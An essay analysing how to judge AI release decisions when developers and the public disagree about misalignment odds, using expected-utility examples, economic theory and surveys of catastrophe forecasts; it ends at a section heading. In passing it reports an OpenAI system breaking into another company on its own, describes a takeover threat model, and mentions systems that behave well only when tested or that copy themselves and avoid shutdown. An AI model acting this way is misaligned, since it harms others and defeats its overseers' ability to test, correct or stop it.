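# Judging AI safety policy when AI developers and the public disagree about the odds of misalignment

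## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, mostly decide for themselves when a new system is safe enough to release. Other people then bear part of the remaining risk, including people who never use the system and never agreed to the risk. Many of these people consider the danger much greater than the company does. Welfare economics, which judges policies by their effect on people's well-being, normally handles such conflicts by letting each person assess their own prospects. This method works poorly when the assessments rest on contradictory beliefs, and economists and philosophers have spent several decades looking for a replacement.

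In the United States, AI safety decisions depend mostly on the developer's own judgment. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability on a scale it had written itself, and said that the rating called for stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI delayed a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Both decisions may well have been right, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

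Public rules leave much of AI risk management to the developers. Under California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). At the federal level, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to read the results. They announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society criticized the accord, saying that developers make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have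 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Six weeks after the accord, a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying any new models.

### Six terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) mentions a mild case, in which a social-media algorithm maximizes the time people spend on it at the cost of their well-being. Cases that could end in catastrophe matter most for a release decision.

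A state is one complete way the world might turn out. "The system is misaligned" and "the system is aligned" are two states, and on release day nobody knows for certain which is true. A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before seeing the evidence in question. For example, an engineer might estimate the probability that a new model is misaligned before the safety tests come back. The expected utility of a choice is the value of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up over all states. A release that will probably do some good can therefore have negative expected utility if the unlikely bad outcome is bad enough.

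A Pareto improvement is a change that someone prefers and nobody opposes, with each person judging by their own beliefs. For example, when a developer fixes a flaw in a chatbot, the fix is a Pareto improvement if some users are glad of it and nobody minds.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in making it. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into another AI company on its own, an incident that Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, cites among the reasons for growing alarm. The company on the receiving end had no say in how OpenAI ran its system. Guerreiro and colleagues put the same idea into a formula. A household's well-being in their model is

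v = y + (u − E[i²] − p) × I − E[e²]

where y is income, u the benefit of using an AI product, p its price, and I equals 1 if the household buys the product and 0 if it does not. The harm i falls on users, for instance when the product manipulates them. The harm e comes from other people's use and grows with the number of users. A household that refuses to buy sets I to zero and escapes i, but e stands outside the bracket, so the household suffers it anyway. The model allows for values of e large enough to count as catastrophes.

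### The release example

A simple example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, makes the conflict precise. A lab has finished a new system and must either release it or hold it back. If the system is aligned, release is worth +10 in some unit of well-being, summed over everyone. If it is misaligned, release is worth −100. Holding it back is worth 0 either way. The lab puts the probability of misalignment at 2%, and the public puts it at 20%.

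| | System aligned | System misaligned | Expected utility at the lab's 2% | Expected utility at the public's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −100 | +7.8 | −12 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lab expects a net gain of 7.8 (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 9.8 − 2 = 7.8), while the public expects a net loss of 12 (0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = 8 − 20 = −12).

Between them lies a cutoff probability, the chance of catastrophe above which release does more expected harm than good. For a probability p of misalignment, release is worth

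10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

which is zero when p = 10/110, or about 9.1%. In general the cutoff is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. Each extra percentage point of p takes 1.1 off the value of release, so the 18 points between 2% and 20% account for the whole distance of 19.8 between +7.8 and −12. The lab and the public put the same value on every outcome. If the lab came to believe 20%, it would hold the system back, and if the public came to believe 2%, it would ask for the release.

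Which side of the cutoff two people's beliefs fall on matters more here than how far apart those beliefs are. Someone at 15% and someone at 60% agree that the lab should wait, even though they disagree greatly about the danger. Someone at 8% would let the lab proceed and someone at 10% would not, though their estimates are almost the same. The cutoff also depends on the stakes. If the loss from misalignment were 1,000 instead of 100, the cutoff would fall to just under 1%, and even the lab, with its estimate of 2%, would hold back.

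The Pareto criterion cannot resolve the case. The public opposes release and the lab opposes holding back, so neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other. The same is true whenever the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Evidence might bring the two sides together, though perhaps slowly. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that an aligned system always passes a certain safety test and a misaligned one passes it half the time. If the system passes, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the lab's estimate of the probability of misalignment falls from 2% to about 1%, and the public's from 20% to about 11%. Both sides would have reasoned correctly and be less worried, but the public would still want the lab to wait. A second pass, independent of the first, would lower the public's estimate to about 6% and end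 the dispute. But this assumes that the two sides agree on how often a misaligned system would pass. Someone who suspects that such a system would behave well whenever it is tested would learn almost nothing from either pass.

In the release example, the lab weighs everyone's losses in full, so it and the public disagree only about the probability. This leaves out the familiar conflict that arises because a lab collects revenue from a release while other people bear much of the damage. Suppose the lab counted the full benefit of 10 but only a tenth of the loss. Its cutoff would then be 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, and it would release the system even if it fully accepted the public's estimate of 20%. Economists' standard remedy is to make the lab pay for the expected harm to others. That requires some agreement on how large the expected harm is, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that such charges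 generally fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

It is also a simplification to pair an optimistic lab with a worried public, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model. Swenson recalls that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Amodei was speaking of AI as a whole and not of a single release, so his estimate cannot be used directly in the example, but it shows that some insiders are alarmed too.

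### Why economists defer to tastes and hesitate over beliefs

If the lab and the public differed only in their preferences, most economists would not call either mistaken. The clearest case for treating beliefs differently is a pair of examples in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014).

Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes one apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes one banana as much as two apples. They trade so that Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas, and each is happier than before.

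Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. They bet their dollars on it. If oil is above $100, Ann takes both dollars, and otherwise Bill does. Neither minds risk as such, and each expects to come out ahead.

On paper the two stories are one. Write x₁ for apples, or for dollars if oil is above $100, and x₂ for bananas, or for dollars if it is not. The two people's utilities are then

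Alice or Ann: (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂

Bob or Bill: (1/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂

Everyone starts with one unit of each good and a utility of 1. After the exchange one person holds two units of x₁, the other holds two units of x₂, and both have a utility of 4/3. Both exchanges are Pareto improvements by the usual definition, and they are equally large.

The two trades differ in what the fractions stand for. Alice's 2/3 describes how much she enjoys apples, which she knows better than anyone else, so an onlooker has no reason to talk her out of the trade. Ann's 2/3 is a claim about the oil market, and if it is right, Bill's 1/3 is wrong. Their bet also adds no money. For any single probability q that oil ends above $100, Ann can expect 2q dollars and Bill 2 − 2q, which add up to the two dollars they started with. Any expected gain for one is therefore an expected loss for the other, and if a broker took a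 fee, at least one of them would lose in expectation at every value of q. Gilboa and colleagues make the contrast clearer by changing the fractions to 1 and 0. Alice then gets no enjoyment from bananas and Bob gets none from apples, so their trade still makes sense. But Ann and Bill are then certain of opposite outcomes, and in a year one of them will turn out to have been wrong.

Gilboa and colleagues also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who pointed out that people can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities but not about what their own tastes should be.

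The distinction depends on what probabilities mean, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that their argument is useless on two views of them. On the first, probabilities are scientific quantities that careful people can measure, so disagreement is a measurement error and ends once the error is pointed out. They reply that no such measurement exists for many important questions. Nobody can determine the chance of a war in the Middle East next year the way one can for three tosses of a fair coin, and predictions vary even in climate science, with its large body of solid knowledge. On the second view, which some draw from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of what people choose, and it is a confusion to ask whether they are correct. Ann and Bill would then be no different from Alice and Bob. Gilboa and colleagues grant that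 this view is coherent but find that hardly anyone lives by it. People revise probabilities on new information, consult experts about them and criticize one another's odds as unreasonable, and they seldom do any of this with tastes. Their own position, between these two, is that there is a fact about how the world works, but nobody knows it fully, and reasonable people model it differently and can sometimes learn that they were wrong.

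Gilboa and colleagues were thinking mainly of financial markets, but their middle position seems to fit the odds of misalignment well. Whether a given system is misaligned is a question of fact, and there is no long record of similar systems from which to estimate a frequency. So the lab's 2% and the public's 20% are more like Ann's and Bill's fractions than like Alice's and Bob's. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. A single release may never reveal whose estimate was better, since a system that turns out to be aligned is compatible with both figures. Also, unlike Ann and Bill, who each agreed to their bet, the public in the release example has not agreed to anything.

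A regulator can seldom just find the correct probability of misalignment and apply it. As Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) explain in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, the regulator usually cannot observe the true probability either, and has the same trouble as everyone else in telling good estimates from bad ones on the available data. They trace differences in belief to three sources: mistakes in handling evidence (such as overconfidence), different information, and different priors. Different information can explain only part of the gap between a lab and the public, even though the lab has run tests that outsiders have not seen. By a well-known result in economic theory, rational people who began with the same prior cannot go on disagreeing once their beliefs are common knowledge. A disagreement that survives years of public argument therefore probably comes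 partly from different priors or faulty reasoning, either of which may affect the lab as much as its critics.

When beliefs conflict, people can disagree about whether an action has an externality at all. The release imposes an expected loss on other people by the public's probability, but an expected benefit by the lab's. Brunnermeier and colleagues start from the libertarian principle that people may do as they like so long as they do not harm others, and propose to assess the harm by the beliefs of the person who acts. (According to a footnote, one of the three disagrees with this use of the word "externality".) This standard is demanding for two people making a bet, because each has to admit that they expect to win at the other's expense. It demands very little in the release example, because a lab that sincerely believes the probability is 2% expects to harm nobody on balance. Brunnermeier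 and colleagues also require a verdict that holds under every reasonable belief.

Two questions remain open. How should someone outside the dispute judge a particular deployment when the lab's and the public's probabilities of misalignment lead to opposite conclusions and nobody can show which is right? And which rules for AI developers could both sides support without first settling their disagreement?

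## What labs, experts and the public believe about AI catastrophe

Published estimates do not consistently show labs to be more optimistic than the public, as the lab is in the release example. Some of the highest odds of catastrophe come from people who work at AI labs or sit on their boards. When forecasters recently asked experts and members of the public about serious AI accidents, the public gave the lower probability. The estimates also concern different events with different deadlines, so it is hard to say which group is more worried.

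### What the numbers measure

Dario Amodei, for example, gave a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, restates this in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That is a much stronger claim, because the future could go very badly without everyone dying, for instance under a permanent dictatorship.

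The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* explains that the panel collects forecasts over three years from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, which defined a catastrophe as AI directly killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 2% by 2050. Experts' forecasts depended heavily on the speed of progress. The median was 1% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5% if AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

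Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" is defined more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts in which a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years under business as usual. A large enough financial crash would qualify even if nobody died, whereas a catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill about 800 million people.

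The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four waves between 2016 and 2024, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. One question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and existential risk was not the main answer. The two results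 are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Researchers have also asked AI models how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

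The highest estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10% (Ali, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes further estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

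Two months later Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

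| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four leading AI models (median) | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% | Ali |
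| Irving | Human extinction | No date | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Williams | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% | Constantin |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if labs fail to act | Within three years | Near 50% | EconoTimes |

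Some of these estimates can be partly compared. Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so Hubinger, who puts extinction within a decade above 10%, must also put LEAP's catastrophe by 2050 above 10%. That is at least five times the median LEAP expert's estimate. Christiano's figures don't support a similar inference, because a takeover could leave most people alive. Williams's 70% is conditional, and turning it into an overall estimate requires knowing how likely Williams thinks the condition is. For example, if regulation or a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the overall estimate would be 40%.

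None of the rows gives the probability that a particular new system is misaligned, which is what the release example needs.

### Are developers optimists?

Few leaders of top AI developers talk like optimists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement, quoted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2026, leaders of frontier companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Outside experts are calmer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent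 superintelligence. Such warnings are some evidence of what the leaders believe, but predicting superintelligence also advertises their products. The employees who speak up are not a random sample either, so their views may differ from those of the rest of the staff.

Field's survey fits the usual picture of AI developers somewhat better. It drew 111 replies from 1,090 invitations. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people working in industry averaged 3.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. The industry group was also more likely to want artificial general intelligence built as fast as possible (36%, against 23% of academics). But only 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 were safety researchers, and the industry respondents did not have to work at a frontier lab. The industry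 group was also the least inclined to think that safety work wastes time.

Optimism about AI is different from a lab's confidence that it is safer than its rivals. No survey seems to have asked lab employees to compare their own company's odds of causing a catastrophe with a competitor's, so the common suspicion that every lab trusts itself most is unconfirmed. If true, it could explain why people release systems that frighten them.

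The release example can show how. Suppose a lab puts the probability that its system is misaligned at 10%, just above the cutoff of 9.1%. By its own reckoning release is worth −1, and it should hold back. Now suppose it expects a rival to fill the gap with a similar system that has a 15% chance of misalignment, which is worth 10 − 110 × 0.15 = −6.5. If releasing first would keep the rival's system off the market, the lab will choose −1 over −6.5. It expects to do harm and releases anyway. Every lab can reason this way about every other, although they cannot all be the safest. And if the rival releases regardless, the first lab has only added a second danger. (Competition also tends to hand the first move to whichever lab worries least.)

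Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that the labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This was partly because, if China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, the American labs would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

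An insider who is alarmed about AI as a whole can also consistently approve a release, because each release may carry only a small part of the total risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe over a decade at 10% and expects twenty major releases in that time, all equally dangerous and independent of one another. Each release then carries a risk of only about 0.5%, since 0.995 to the twentieth power is roughly 0.9, and that may look acceptable when each release is judged alone. But if a lab accepted the release example's 2% risk for each of twenty independent releases, it would have about a 33% chance of releasing at least one misaligned system.

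### What the public has actually been asked

Most polls of the public measure whether people think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% thought it was and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Results were similar earlier in the year, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and 71% and 2% in May (YouGov, 2026). Pew also found that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society.

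These poll results don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. People may think AI is moving too fast because they fear extinction, fear for their jobs, or are tired of seeing it everywhere. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers.

LEAP asked the public, experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Contrary to the usual picture, the public's median answer was the lowest, at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so a high answer need not reflect fear of misalignment. The institute's published highlights include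 no estimate from the public for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the public's 20% in the release example remains an assumption.

Ordinary people may give a lower figure partly because they expect less of AI. In the previous LEAP wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panelists estimated when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Members of the public were also less likely to predict that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (42%, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters).

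People can oppose a release because they expect little benefit from it, even if they have no unusual fear of catastrophe. In the release example, a person who thinks an aligned system would be worth only +2 instead of +10 has a cutoff of 2/102, or slightly under 2%. That person could accept the lab's 2% estimate and still narrowly oppose the release. Part of the apparent disagreement over the odds of misalignment may therefore be a disagreement over how beneficial AI would be, which better safety evidence would do little to settle.

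### Why informed people still differ

Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts probably explains some of the disagreement among AI professionals. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The respondents least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that better communication should start with these concepts. But the causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

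*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023 that tested what happens when people learn the other side's arguments. The project brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They considered existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organizers defined as extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years.

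At the start of the debate, the median skeptic gave AI catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

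The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if this happened by 2030, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Most other cruxes would change minds on only one side. The concerned group's views depended on how alignment research went, while the skeptics' views depended on whether lethal technologies emerged and whether AI was shown to seek power.

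The skeptics said they would respond to real demonstrations, and there have since been some alarming ones. The LEAP wave with the 2% estimate closed in June 2026, a month before an OpenAI system broke into another AI company, so it cannot show whether such incidents have changed anyone's views.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant 88%). The skeptics also saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. They disagreed mostly about timing and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the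 main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

The disagreement rested on different views of how the world works. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments and reasoned from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that vanished from most continents after humans arrived. Even so, one skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. If the stakes are large enough, both probabilities are above the cutoff for acting.

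The project had few participants, and staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, had helped pick the concerned group. An analysis of a much larger set of arguments suggests something similar. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which could be definitions, claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims or judgments about what is good. The models then compared the reasoning behind opposing conclusions and marked where it conflicted.

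On existential risk, the guests differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in discussions of AI companions, where guests disagreed partly about what counts as real human connection. The method may miss some conflicts over values, because speakers often left their value judgments unstated and the models had to infer them. Podcast guests also don't represent the general public, which has lower hopes for AI and may therefore disagree with the labs for different reasons.

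*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found something comparable in economics, in a survey of economists, AI experts, forecasters and 401 members of the public (sample described in the institute's own *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Evidence can in principle settle a causal dispute like this, but for catastrophe the decisive evidence would be either the catastrophe itself or many decades without one.

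### What lasting disagreement implies

The first section used, without naming it, a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people start with the same prior, revise it correctly on different evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, then those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

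This works because an estimate carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose the lab and the public both start with a 20% estimate that a system is misaligned, and the lab, after private tests, honestly announces 2%. The lab must have seen evidence about 12 times as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. That is equivalent to between three and four passes in a row on the test in the first section, which a misaligned system passes half the time. A member of the public who believed all this about the lab, and had no evidence of their own, would adopt the 2% without seeing the tests. If both sides had private evidence, they might have to exchange estimates several times before they agreed, possibly on a number neither had started with.

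Real disputes do not end like this. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2.13%, and the experts put it at 12%, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They note that this would be puzzling under some assumptions about the participants, and Aumann's assumptions are of that kind.

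When two sides have known each other's figures for years and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have different priors, one or both may be reasoning badly, or one may doubt that the other's number is an honest and competent summary of the evidence. Such doubt is natural when the number comes from a company with a product to sell. Outside audits could help with this, since they let the public rely on the evidence without relying on the lab. Bad reasoning can sometimes be pointed out. Different priors are harder to resolve, because the rules of probability determine how to revise a prior but seldom which one to start with. Someone who starts from the slow pace of history and someone who starts from the extinction of the mammoths may both reason correctly and still take a very long time to agree.

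## When people agree on a policy for opposite reasons

People who disagree about the odds of misalignment may still want the same policy. Economists usually treat such agreement as decisive. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, anyone who judges on society's behalf should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) objected that the principle treats agreement for shared reasons the same as agreement for contradictory reasons, which he called spurious unanimity.

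Mongin assumes that everyone is rational, in the sense that each person has coherent probabilities and values and prefers whatever has the highest expected utility. He thought it would be too easy to dismiss unanimous preferences by saying that people are sometimes confused. In his cases, each person's reasons hold up on their own, and the problem arises when someone tries to combine them.

### Why bare agreement is not a reason

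Mongin imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to rank two options for society. His argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not in itself such a reason.
3. The observer may consider only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add reasons of their own.

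The observer's reasons can therefore come only from the reasons people already have. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no way to choose between them and can't judge the policy just from the fact that people agree on it.

Economists are most likely to resist the second premise. Mongin replies that preferring reading to exercise doesn't show that a person ought to read, or that libraries deserve more public money, even if everyone shares that preference. People also prefer things that are bad for them, such as smoking. Defenders of the Pareto principle will find the third premise hard to give up, since much of the principle's appeal is that it lets individuals' judgments count and keeps the official's own opinions out of the decision.

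Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between two countries. One is poor but peaceful, with old crafts and farming that does little harm to the environment. Its neighbor has modernized fast, damaging its traditions and its environment. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods, people and techniques that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life. They expect the neighbor's businesses to ignore such a small market, so that the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone therefore supports the bridge, which an international organization will build as soon as the people agree.

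Mongin argues that the organization should not use this agreement to justify the bridge. The people who love the old ways will regret the bridge if the flood comes, and the modernizers will gain almost nothing they wanted if it doesn't.

### An early release that both sides want

Mongin also gives a general recipe for such cases. Take two people, an event E and two consequences, c and c′. Person 1 thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c. Person 2 thinks E is less likely than not and prefers c′. Option a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, and option b does the reverse. For either person, the expected utility of a minus that of b is

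[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

where P stands for the person's probabilities and U for the value they put on each consequence. Both brackets are positive for person 1 and both are negative for person 2, so the product is positive for each of them and both choose a. They disagree about the facts and about what is good, and the two disagreements cancel out.

Mongin does not discuss AI, but his method also fits a dispute over when to release an AI system. In this invented case, supporters of strict controls on AI think an early release will alarm people and lead to strict controls, while a late one would attract little notice. Opponents think an early release will calm people by letting them get used to the system, while a long wait would let fears build until legislators impose controls. Each group values the rules it wants at 10 and the alternative at 0. E is the event that an early release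 leads to strict controls and a late one does not. If E is false, a late release leads to strict controls and an early one does not.

| | Probability of E | Value of strict controls | Value of few controls | Expected utility of early release | Expected utility of late release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of controls | 80% | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Opponents of controls | 30% | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

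Both groups want the early release, and the lab could truthfully announce that even its critics support the schedule. But good evidence about how early releases affect the public would end this agreement. Opponents of controls would want to wait if the evidence showed that early releases provoke controls, and supporters of controls would want to wait if it showed that early releases calm people. The lab would also have won everyone's support without anyone considering whether the system is misaligned.

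An early release is right if either the supporters or the opponents of controls are right about everything. It could still be a bad choice, because one group could be right about the effects of a release and the other about the merits of controls. Suppose strict controls are desirable, but the probability that an early release leads to them is only 30%. Early release is then worth 3 and late release 7. If few controls are better and the probability is 80%, early release is worth 2 and late release 8. So two of the four combinations of forecast and values favor an early release and two favor waiting.

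People want or fear strict controls because of what they expect the controls to do, so the difference in values may be another difference in beliefs. Mongin finds merit in the general point that every consequence leads to further, uncertain ones. The distinction matters little to the observer, though, because the two groups' reasons conflict whether they differ in values or only in beliefs.

Such cases are possible whenever two sides have opposite values and even slightly different beliefs. Mongin shows this within Savage's theory, where any event can be divided into less likely ones. For example, the lab puts the probability of misalignment at 2% and the public puts it at 20%. If a lottery has a 56% chance of winning, the probability that the system is aligned and the lottery pays out is about 55% for the lab (0.98 × 0.56) and about 45% for the public (0.80 × 0.56). These estimates fall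 on opposite sides of 50%, as the recipe requires. If the two sides also wanted opposite things, someone could design a choice that both would make for opposite reasons. The construction is artificial, so we can learn little from it about how often real policies have this pattern.

Spurious unanimity is no reason to support or oppose a policy. Mongin stresses that his observer is not committed to opposing the bridge. An observer may well support the early release too, for example because tests put the probability of misalignment far below the 9.1% cutoff. Those tests would justify the release just as well if half the population objected.

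### What people expected from a slowdown in 2026

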